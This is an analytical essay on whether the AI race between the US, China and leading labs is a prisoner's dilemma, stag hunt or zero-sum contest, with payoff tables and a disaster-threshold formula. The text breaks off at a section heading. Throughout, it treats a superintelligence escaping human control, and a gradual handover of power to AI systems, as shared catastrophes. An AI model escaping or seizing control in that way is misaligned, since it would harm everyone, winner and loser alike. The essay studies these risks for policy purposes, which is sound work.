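# Is the AI Race a Zero-Sum Contest, a Deterrence Standoff, or a Race in Which It Matters Who Wins?

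## The players, the prize and the basic games

The AI race is the competition among companies, and among the governments behind them, to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. Some of the people leading these efforts say openly that the race could end in disaster. Their usual reason for continuing is that their rivals would build the technology even if they stopped.

In the national form of this argument, "they" means China. Elgan (2026) collected several statements of it in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same month that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, points out that "they" can just as easily be a rival company, such as DeepMind, Anthropic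 or OpenAI.

Company leaders tend to add that their own firm is the careful one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that not building AI leaves it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. He calls for "pacing", which means developing AI no faster than safety work allows. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) explains that Anthropic was founded on the idea that a careful company at the frontier pulls the others toward its safety practices, making the total risk lower than if the company did not exist.

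The argument for racing looks like a simple comparison of risks, and sometimes that comparison does favor racing. Katzke and Futerman (2024) give an example in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper against racing. Suppose US officials see a 10 percent chance that their own superintelligent system would escape control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the US does not. If they also consider Chinese domination no better than loss of control, building is the safer choice, because a 10 percent risk is lower than a 20 percent risk of something at least as bad.

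The weak point in this sum is the 20, which treats China's decision as fixed. Chinese officials are making their own calculations, based partly on what they expect the United States to do. If an American pause would lower the 20 to 5, the same reasoning favors pausing, but if a pause would leave it at 20 or raise it, the case for building stands. The argument therefore depends on how each side's choice affects the other's, which is what game theory studies.

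### Who is racing, and for what

A handful of American companies do most of the building. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest engines of AI innovation. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the heads of Meta, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia joined them at a White House meeting in September. These firms are players in their own right. By Segal's figures, US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while Washington put roughly $3.3 billion into AI research outside defense in the 2025 fiscal year. China trails in computing power but has its own developers. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by Roussel,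 Lauwaert and colleagues (2026). Another developer, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a survey of Chinese reactions by jacquesthibs (2026).

The two governments are harder to read. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes Washington's terms to the companies as press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. The self-policing rests on a voluntary accord between Trump and six firms that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The American position on China has changed within weeks. At the start of October, Trump was rejecting calls to work with Beijing on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). On November 20, the day after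 meeting Xi Jinping, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails".

Beijing has sent mixed signals too. It dismissed Amodei's September slowdown plan, which also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China, as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Two months later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival, but, as jacquesthibs notes, it did not call for slowing down.

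What they may be racing toward is superintelligence: AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. (The phrase now needs care in American documents. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that the US government has made "Super Intelligence" its preferred term for AI in general, so a federal memo that uses the words may be about an ordinary chatbot.)

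The national argument for racing assumes that a very capable machine would also bring a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made that assumption explicit in 2024 when he wrote that those with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Katzke and Futerman observe that such an advantage requires a sudden jump in capability. If the gains came gradually, rivals would have time to build their own systems and keep up.

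States racing for the prize also risk loss of control, a disaster in which a superintelligence escapes human direction and ruins winner and loser alike. Roussel and colleagues therefore give each state three possible outcomes. It can win safely, or it can lose safely, which means that its rival wins but it survives and may even share in the benefits. The third outcome is a catastrophe, in which case it makes no difference who was ahead.

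### How to read a payoff table

Game theorists reduce a contest like this to a table. Two players, A and B, each choose to race (develop at full speed) or pause (stop developing). Each player assigns a number, called a payoff, to each of the four possible outcomes. By convention, each player gets R (the reward) if both pause and P (the punishment) if both race. If only one races, that player gets T (the temptation) and the one who pauses gets S (the sucker's payoff).

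*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the following payoffs for building nuclear weapons. Racing lowers a player's payoff by 1. A player who races alone takes 2 from the other, so the racer ends with 2 − 1 = 1 and the other with −2. If both race, neither can take anything and each ends with −1. If both pause, both stay at 0. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B pauses | B races |
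|---|---|---|
| A pauses | R, R = 0, 0 | S, T = −2, 1 |
| A races | T, S = 1, −2 | P, P = −1, −1 |

A's best reply is the choice that gives A the most, given what B does. If B pauses, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing, so A should race. If B races, A gets −2 by pausing and −1 by racing, so A should still race. In this table, racing is A's best reply whatever B does, which makes it A's dominant choice. B faces the same numbers, so racing is dominant for B too. Both race and get −1 each, when they could both have had 0 by pausing.

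That outcome is an equilibrium because each player's choice is a best reply to the other's, so neither gains by changing course alone. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, as the example shows, and a game can have more than one. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who have different favorite coffee shops but care most about being together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, so the theory does not determine which shop each friend should choose.

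### Five games in one table

The basic games depend only on the order of the four payoffs, and two comparisons determine every best reply. The best reply to a rival who pauses is to race if T exceeds R, and the best reply to a rival who races is to race if P exceeds S. If racing is the best reply in both cases, comparing R with P shows whether the players would have preferred to pause together.

| Game | Order of payoffs | What it predicts |
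|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both race, though both would prefer that neither did. |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One races and the other gives way, and each wants to be the one that races. |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both race, and both prefer that to a joint pause. |
| Harmony | R > T > S > P | Both pause, with no need for a treaty. |

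Harmony requires only R > T and S > P. Chicken and the stag hunt each also have an equilibrium in which the players choose at random with fixed odds. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma. In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. The one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both crash.

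Researchers have found AI situations to fit most of these. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a deadlock, with payoffs in each round of T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Two players who both cut corners do better in any single round than two who both take care, but they build up a risk of losing everything over the whole race. Without that risk they would average 68 points against 59 for the careful pair, and their advantage disappears once the risk passes about 13 percent. A game that is a deadlock in each round can therefore still lead both players to a worse result over the whole race.

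The strength of the opening argument depends on which game in the table is being played. In a prisoner's dilemma, it is sound if the payoffs stay the same, because the rival will race whatever we do and racing is our best reply. Promises can't change that result unless something also alters the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing. In chicken, the same premise supports the opposite conclusion, because if the rival really is going to race, our best reply is to stay out. In a deadlock, the argument is unnecessary, since neither side wanted a joint pause to begin with.

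In a stag hunt, the argument for racing can be self-fulfilling. Each side races only because it expects the other to, and each takes the other's racing as proof that it was right. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown. The United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing, only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing regardless. This plan makes most sense in a stag hunt, where a believable pause gives the other side a reason to pause too, because in a prisoner's dilemma it would give the other side a head start.

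The two players may also rank the outcomes differently. Roussel and colleagues describe a case where the leader prefers to pause because it is likely to win anyway and fears catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. Their model has only two players, both states, which they justify by how few places have the necessary computing power and talent. This is convenient, but it leaves out companies, which may be playing a different game with one another than their governments are.

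### Three accounts of the race

The five games describe patterns of payoffs but not where the payoffs come from. People who argue about the AI race have three different views of their source.

One basic game is the zero-sum contest, in which every gain to one side is an equal loss to the other, so no outcome is better or worse for both. A Lowy Institute article criticizes the word "race" for suggesting something similar, with a finish line, a winner and a loser.

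In a deterrence standoff, each side holds back from a bid for superintelligence because the other can credibly threaten to leave it worse off for trying. The threat may be to retaliate afterwards, as with nuclear weapons, or to sabotage the bid before it succeeds, as in the proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

In the remaining picture, it matters who wins for two reasons. A careless winner can lose control of its AI and ruin everyone, and the loser may hate even a safe winner's values or be able to live with them. Each player has to weigh its chance of winning against the chance that its hurry causes the disaster.

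### Payoffs are beliefs

None of these payoffs can be observed directly. Each one reflects what a player believes will happen and how much it wants that outcome, and a government will act on a mistaken belief just as it would on a true one. The game can therefore change when beliefs or preferences change, even if the technology stays the same.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organization RAND, models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can stand in for people at most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first, but if either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm when the technology arrives. That harm covers misuse, war between great powers and loss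 of control.

In an illustrative example, coming first is worth 10 and coming second 2, and a country that holds back alone has a one in four chance of being first. If both hold back, they have even odds, so each expects 6. If they believe the shared cost is 1, accelerating alone is worth 7, accelerating together 5 and holding back alone 3, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If they come to believe the cost is 3, those payoffs fall to 5, 3 and 1, while holding back together is still worth 6. The game is then a stag hunt, although the prize and the odds have not changed.

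In the model, both countries have the same beliefs, but the real players may not. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies take human-level AI seriously but do not yet expect superintelligence. If that is right, they may see the race as an ordinary commercial one, while some of their American counterparts see it as the last contest that matters. American fear of China would then be based partly on a plan to build superintelligence that the Chinese side does not have.

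It is also unclear whether taking AI more seriously makes restraint easier. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that it does not, because if both governments believe in the danger, both will also see that military and economic predominance is at stake. Their estimate of the prize then rises along with their fear. Katzke and Futerman start from the same link but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a system strong enough to defeat a superpower's military would be just as deadly to its own maker if it escaped control. If they are right, a government cannot raise its estimate of the prize without also raising its estimate of the danger. Whether T stays above R then depends on which of the two rises faster, once each is weighted by its probability.

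## What a zero-sum contest is, and whether an AI race is one

A two-player game is zero-sum if the payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. The total doesn't have to be zero. Two companies splitting a fixed market always have 100 percent between them, and subtracting 50 percentage points from each share makes the total zero without changing what either company should do. Because the total is fixed, the players rank the outcomes in opposite orders.

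A game is therefore not zero-sum if both players prefer one outcome to another. The nuclear weapons example above is not zero-sum, because both players prefer the joint pause (0 each) to the joint race (−1 each).

In a simple example of a zero-sum AI race between two players, winning is worth 9 and losing is worth −9. If only one player races, that player is sure to win. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, so the expected payoff is 0 for each.

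| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −9, 9 |
| A races | 9, −9 | 0, 0 |

Racing is dominant here, as it is in a prisoner's dilemma, but the players do no worse when both race than when both pause, because their odds are even either way. The same is true of every symmetric zero-sum game, because players who make the same choice split the fixed total equally, so R equals P. Such a game lies on the border between the prisoner's dilemma, where R is higher than P, and deadlock, where P is higher than R.

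A player in a zero-sum contest doesn't need to guess the rival's intentions. A can compare the worst result of each choice (−9 for pausing, 0 for racing) and pick the choice whose worst result is best. Game theorists call this minimax play. It would be too pessimistic in most games, but in a zero-sum game the rival gains exactly what A loses, so the rival wants A's worst case. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any such game with finitely many choices, the most A can guarantee itself equals the least B can hold it to, if both can randomize their choices.

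Agreements are useless in a zero-sum game, because any treaty that makes one side better off makes the other worse off by the same amount, and the losing side won't sign. Helping the rival is always a loss. If American researchers found a way to keep a superintelligence under control, and sharing it made China better off at all, the United States would be worse off by the same amount. Damaging the rival's project would be as good as improving one's own.

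"Winner takes all" describes how players divide a prize, and people often confuse it with "zero-sum". Suppose two firms each spend 6 competing for a contract worth 10 that only one can win. The winner ends with 4 and the loser with −6, a total of −2. If they had spent nothing and tossed a coin for the contract, each could have expected 5. The winner takes everything in both cases, but the contest is not zero-sum, because both firms would have preferred the coin toss. Conversely, two companies that split a fixed market 60 to 40 are in a zero-sum contest, though neither takes all.

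### The argument in three premises

To get from the national case for racing to a zero-sum contest, one has to accept three premises:

1. The first side to reach superintelligence gains a decisive advantage.
2. The advantage is exclusive and lasting, so rivals cannot copy it or catch up in time.
3. No outcome is bad for both sides, or the players do not care about such outcomes.

The first two premises only establish that the winner takes all. The third is needed to make the contest zero-sum, but people debating the race in public discuss the first two far more.

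### Would the first to arrive dominate?

Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case for the first premise in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to supply the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers working day and night, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He finds it plausible that a few months would be enough if AI systems improved themselves very quickly.

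The Gulf War comparison supports the claim about a longer lead better than the claim about a lead of months. The coalition's advantage came from bombs, aircraft and tank sights that it had already built and delivered to its forces. A country a few months ahead in AI might have better designs for all of these but would still need factories to produce them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite slow progress in robotics as a reason to doubt that AI will soon produce enough weapons. Aschenbrenner's argument for a lead of months therefore relies on things that need less manufacturing, such as hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders, and new bioweapons.

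Even a large military advantage may not let its holder impose its will. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to get the political result it wanted. Aschenbrenner's example is the 1991 war, in which superior technology destroyed an Iraqi army in four days. A later American war in Iraq showed that such a victory does little to determine who governs afterwards. A superintelligence might be as good at policing and persuasion as at fighting, and Aschenbrenner expects it would be for a dictator who had one, but this is a further assumption.

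A rival with nuclear weapons would be even harder to defeat. A country with 300 warheads that lost 99 percent of them in a surprise attack would have three left, enough to destroy three cities. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence could overcome this with sensors that find even the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones that sabotage the launchers, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each missile that is still launched. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI could make nuclear forces easier to find and attack, but they see this mainly as a danger. A government that only suspects its rival of having such a capability has reason to put its missiles on hair-trigger alert. The attacker would also have to be almost certain that an untested plan would work, because it would lose cities of its own if the plan failed even slightly.

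Another question is how AI would become national power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes five mechanisms by which the United States or China might gain or lose power as artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. It concludes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". One of the mechanisms is loss of control, so on this account AGI could also weaken the country that builds it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks a similar question of Amodei: how does a marginal lead on a frontier model become military domination, when manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics also matter?

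The balance of power could still change. A paper from OpenAI on international security argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic growth have often shifted that balance more than particular weapons have. Its examples include the marine chronometer, which let navies find their longitude, and the electric telegraph. Such a shift can be very large even if there is no point at which one side has won.

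### How long would a lead last?

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* examines the second premise by looking at older inventions. Edison, Benz and Ford got rich, but all developed countries now have electricity and cars, and none of these inventions gave one country lasting control over the rest. Alexander distinguishes technologies that come in degrees from those a country either has or lacks. The United States' enemies had slightly worse planes when it built stealth bombers but nothing comparable when it built nuclear weapons, though even that monopoly lasted only from 1945 to 1949. Alexander expects AI to resemble the bomber, unless at some threshold it begins to improve itself so fast that a rival six months behind can never catch up. He doubted that this would happen, but he was writing before GPT-5 came out.

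Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar view by imagining AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might be able to defeat one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A decisive advantage would then require a long lead, and followers have several ways to keep the lead short. They can steal the finished model or "distill" it, which means training their own model on the answers the leader's product gives to ordinary customers. If they can do neither, they may sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security in 2025 at about level two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level can withstand the best-equipped states.

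Aschenbrenner agrees about the theft. He wrote in 2024 that security at American labs was so poor that China could easily steal their key algorithms, or even a complete automated researcher. His second premise, that the lead would be exclusive, therefore holds only if the labs secure themselves first.

The best evidence on how leads grow or fade comes from a simulation, and it gives some support to both sides. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) modeled a leading and a following economy that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware. Each of the 4,000 runs covered 20 years and gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. In about a fifth of the runs, the system was stable and the gap tended to close. In about half, the leader's income grew to 100 times the follower's. In the rest, the economies diverged more slowly, and the leader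 ended up about 30 percent richer on average.

The hundredfold gap depended mostly on self-improvement. Of the runs that reached it, 96 percent included an intelligence explosion, in which a lead in AI speeds up the leader's further progress. In nearly all the others, the leader kept investing its extra income in hardware. The toughest policy Sytsma tested restricted the leader's computing power and supply chains. Once the leader was five times richer, this policy prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of cases with one.

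These percentages are not forecasts, because Sytsma drew the strength of self-improvement evenly from a range of −0.3 to 0.5, which built an intelligence explosion into about five runs in eight. The useful finding is that a lasting lead depends heavily on that one number. Even with an explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years to appear on average, which gives a rival a long time to steal, copy or attack. Sytsma also says that such an economic lead is not the same as being able to coerce anyone, and the model leaves out loss of control.

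So the second premise depends on whether the leader can use its advantage before others copy it. A lead that builds slowly across technology and industry gives followers years to respond, but an advantage that one side could use within weeks might be decisive even if every secret leaked a year later. I don't think that case has a good historical parallel.

### An outcome that is bad for both

Suppose the first two premises are true, and the race described above has one more possible outcome, a loss of control worth −9 to each side. The payoffs for that outcome total −18, while those for every other outcome still total 0. Both sides also prefer a joint pause to a loss of control. The game is therefore no longer zero-sum, even though each side in the example considers losing the race as bad as a loss of control.

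Even a small chance of the disaster can turn the race into a prisoner's dilemma. If a joint race carries a one in ten chance of it, each player expects −0.9 from racing together. Racing is still the best reply to a rival who races, since −0.9 is better than −9, but both players would now prefer the joint pause, at 0. A treaty that was worthless before is now worth 0.9 to each side, if they can make it hold.

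Besides loss of control, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list catastrophic misuse, a preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns and a gradual handover of power to AI systems. All four could happen even if engineers learned to make AI do what its makers intend. Shared benefits, such as a medical treatment that both countries can use, also keep the race from being zero-sum.

Advocates of racing mostly accept that there are shared dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. They then lower the 2 to 1 because of the risks of racing, and the 4 to 3 because they doubt that a lone racer would gain a decisive advantage, and conclude that racing is no longer dominant. But in their final table a player still never does worse by racing, which ties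 with pausing at 3 if the rival pauses and beats it by 1 to 0 if the rival races. Their case against racing therefore depends more on their claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

The race Aschenbrenner describes isn't zero-sum either. He warns repeatedly of self-destruction, and he wants a long American lead partly so that the United States can give up some of it, for instance by delaying six months to check that its systems are safe. His objection to a treaty is about enforcement, since either side could break out of it and sprint for superintelligence. In a zero-sum contest, a treaty would be pointless even if nobody could break it.

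The three premises also work against one another, because a system strong enough to win the prize also endangers its maker, as Katzke and Futerman argued. Alexander adds that a very rapid jump in capability would leave no time to find and fix faults between versions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country has a decisive advantage only while it controls the system that provides it.

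### Caring about the gap

The second half of the third premise is that the players may recognize the disaster but care only about how they compare with each other. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains, as opposed to absolute gains, which are what a state gets regardless of what others get.

We can express this idea with a formula in which a player values each outcome at its own payoff minus r times its rival's payoff. The player cares only about its own payoff if r is 0, and only about the gap between the two payoffs if r is 1. The table applies the formula to player A.

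| Outcome | Payoffs (A, B) | Value to A, r = 0 | Value to A, r = 0.5 | Value to A, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins safely | 9, −9 | 9 | 13.5 | 18 |
| Both pause | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B wins safely | −9, 9 | −9 | −13.5 | −18 |
| Disaster | −9, −9 | −9 | −4.5 | 0 |

When r is 1 for both players, A's value is its payoff minus B's, and B's value is the reverse, so the two always add to zero. This turns any game into a zero-sum game, provided the payoffs are on a common scale. It also makes A indifferent between a joint pause and a disaster that hurts both equally, because the players' payoffs are equal in each case. If the disaster hurt B slightly more, leaving B at −10 and A at −9, A would prefer it to a joint pause. With any r below 1, both players rank an equal disaster below a joint pause, though a higher r makes racing alone more tempting.

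Joseph Grieco made the best-known case for relative gains in 1988. He argued that a state may refuse a beneficial deal if its partner would gain more, because the partner could later become an enemy. His formula takes a state's gain and subtracts k times the amount by which the partner's gain exceeds it. In the terms used here, r = k/(1 + k). A k of 1 gives an r of 0.5 and a k of 9 gives 0.9. No finite k gives an r of 1, so a state in Grieco's model can care a great deal about relative gains and still have some interest in avoiding a shared disaster.

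The number of players also matters. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two rivals, but much less if the original game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less again with more than two competitors. For example, if A and B make a deal worth 2 to each, neither gains on the other. If there is also a third player, C, who gets nothing from the deal, A's rivals gain only 1 on average, so A comes out ahead of that average. Someone who sees the AI race as a contest between two superpowers will therefore expect relative gains to matter more than someone who counts a dozen companies and several governments.

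Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern with the gap to the constraints they face rather than to their preferences. If a rival can use its extra strength to attack, a relative loss today becomes an absolute loss tomorrow. An article on E-IR, a website about international relations, says states can cooperate for absolute gains when they would lose so much in a war that they avoid fighting. This ties r to the first premise. Even a state with no envy has good reason to watch the gap if superintelligence would make conquest easy, though it has less reason if nuclear retaliation would keep conquest ruinous for the attacker.

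But a state that watches the gap for this reason is trying to survive, so it has reason to avoid a disaster that would destroy both it and its rival. Powell's explanation can account for fierce competition, export bans and refusals to share technology, but it does not imply an r of 1 for extinction.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay on a political science website, argues that any good important enough to fight over can be divided, and that dividing it is zero-sum whatever the parties want. This is right about the division, but fighting over the good also does damage. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, A would win a war 60 percent of the time, and war would do 10 worth of damage to each side, so A expects 50 from fighting and B expects 30. Any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both at least as well off as war would.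 World influence may likewise be fixed, with every share for China coming out of someone else's, but both sides could still gain by settling the shares without a dangerous race.

Real players with an r of 1 are hard to find. The Open University's *China and the USA* notes that even many realists, the school most associated with relative gains, do not think states care only about relative position. They expect the concern to be strongest toward a powerful and hostile rival, which is how Washington and Beijing often see each other. In principle, one could estimate r from the sacrifices a state makes. A government that gives up 1 to make its rival lose 2, with no other benefit to itself, has an r of at least 0.5. Restrictions on selling chips to China sacrifice American firms' sales, but they are also meant to protect American security, so they reveal little about pure rivalry.

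Companies are even less likely to qualify. A firm may take losses in a price war to drive out a competitor, but usually for the profits it expects later. A firm with an r of 1 would accept its own bankruptcy as long as its competitor went bankrupt too, but its investors would not.

That leaves disbelief as the more plausible basis for a zero-sum view. An official who thinks loss of control is a fantasy, and expects neither a war nor any benefit that both sides could share, can treat the race as zero-sum without being indifferent to ruin. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that the belief alone that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage could lead to an all-out race. They propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against a rival's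 AI-enabled forces, so that it could withstand a period of being behind.

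## How a disaster that strikes both sides changes the game

In the zero-sum example above, a one in ten chance of losing control during a joint race was enough to create a prisoner's dilemma. That example favored racing, because it assumed that disaster was no worse than losing to the rival and that racing alone carried no risk. If a lone racer can lose control too, and extinction is worse than defeat, racing alone may be a bad choice even for a purely selfish player. For this reason, Grace (2026) doubts in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that AI is clearly an "arms race", writing that going fast "is not clearly good, even selfishly".

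*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, which Vaughn Papenhausen published on the forum LessWrong in 2026, works out when racing alone stops being worthwhile.

### A race with a shared disaster

In Papenhausen's model, a player that wins safely gets W and its rival gets L, which is negative. With probability p, the winner loses control of its system and both players get −D. If neither side builds, both get 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Only the winner's system matters, because the model assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one.

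The essay sets L equal to −W, so losing is as bad as winning is good. The last two columns below use W = 1, L = −1 and D = 9.

| Payoff | The player's situation | Formula | p = 0.05 | p = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T | It races alone | (1 − p)W − pD | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| P | Both race | (1 − p)(W + L)/2 − pD | −0.45 | −1.35 |
| S | It pauses and the rival races | (1 − p)L − pD | −1.4 | −2.2 |

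With a 5 percent risk of disaster, a lone racer has a 95 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 5 percent chance of losing 9, so it expects 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. That is more than the 0 it would get from a joint pause, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs ordered T > R > P > S. With a 15 percent risk, the lone racer expects 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.5. It would now rather pause if its rival pauses, and the game becomes a stag hunt, with payoffs ordered R > T > P > S.

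The switch comes where racing alone is worth exactly as much as a joint pause, so that (1 − p)W = pD. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = W/(W + D)

The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is below a threshold, p*, and a stag hunt when it is above. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, p* is 50 percent. If disaster is 9 times as bad, p* is 10 percent, and if 99 times as bad, 1 percent. Hunter Ash, one of the writers the essay answers, argued that there is no way out of the race unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model, that figure is right only for someone who thinks extinction is no worse than victory is good.

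Papenhausen considers a 9-to-1 ratio of D to W fairly conservative, because disaster means a complete loss of human control and probably extinction. A reader of the essay replied that W might be as large as D or larger, since a winner could shape the whole future to its values, and that an individual leader might hope to escape death from aging. If W were twice D, p* would be 67 percent. But a leader who hopes for a long life can also get it from a superintelligence that arrives later and more safely. If a joint pause would eventually lead to something worth 0.5 to each side instead of 0, racing alone would have to be worth more than 0.5. With W = 1 and D = 9, p* would then fall from 10 percent to 5.

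People who have a view about p but not about D can use the formula in reverse. The game is a stag hunt if D/W is greater than the odds against disaster, which are 19 to 1 at a 5 percent risk, 9 to 1 at 10 percent and about 5.7 to 1 at 15 percent. According to the essay, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. Roussel and colleagues use 15 percent, and cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent of whom saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. Anyone who puts the risk at 10 percent or more and thinks extinction is at least ten times as bad as winning is good should consider the game a stag hunt.

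Policy work still often starts from the prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins by modeling the United States and China in a one-shot version, in which the two sabotage each other even though cooperation would give the highest economic growth.

### If the rival is racing anyway

A large enough D makes a player want to pause with its rival, but it gives the player no reason to pause alone. The advantage of racing against a rival who races is P − S:

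P − S = (1 − p)(W − L)/2

D has dropped out because, if the rival is going to build a superintelligence anyway, a player faces the same chance of disaster whether or not it joins the race. Joining only changes who is likely to win if nothing goes wrong. In the example above, with a 15 percent risk, racing is better than pausing by 0.85, and this would still be true if D were 9,000. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether a player delays or deploys.

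The cancelling depends on the disaster being shared. In Papenhausen's race, holding back alone protects neither player. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, each player builds up its own risk, so a player who takes care lowers that risk even if the other cuts corners.

In a stag hunt, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The essay only identifies verification and assurance as the hard part, but its payoffs imply how much assurance a player needs. Suppose A thinks B will pause with probability q. If B pauses, A gains R − T = 0.5 by pausing too. If B races, A loses P − S = 0.85 by pausing. Pausing is therefore the better bet if 0.5q is greater than 0.85(1 − q), which means q must be more than about 63 percent.

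Now suppose that A regards defeat as being as bad as extinction, so that L is −9 instead of −1. The threshold p* stays at 10 percent because L appears in neither R nor T, since no one can lose the race if both players pause or only one races. But P − S rises from 0.85 to 4.25, so A now needs to be 89 percent sure that B will pause. The essay is right that fear of losing never turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but that fear can still prevent a joint pause by raising the trust it requires.

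| Chance of disaster (p) | Trust needed if L = −1 | Trust needed if L = −9 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 96% |
| 15% | 63% | 89% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 64% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

A player with no idea what its rival will do might put the odds at 50–50. That player should race if the risk is below about 18 percent when L is −1, or below 40 percent when L is −9. Between 10 percent and those figures, two sides can be in a stag hunt where both prefer the joint pause but race because neither knows what the other will do.

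Statements of goodwill do little to show whether a rival would really pause. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts a January 2026 interview with Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The interviewer wanted to know if he would support a pause that all his competitors were certain to join. Hassabis answered "I think so", and Amodei said "I would prefer that". Both sound like players in a stag hunt, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers a joint pause to a joint race. A player who secretly means to race is better off if its rivals believe its promise and stop, since even with a 15 percent risk of disaster, racing alone is worth −0.5 and racing together −1.35. Honest and dishonest players would therefore make the same promise, so a rival learns more from an action that would hurt a player who planned to race.

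### The trust dilemma and its price

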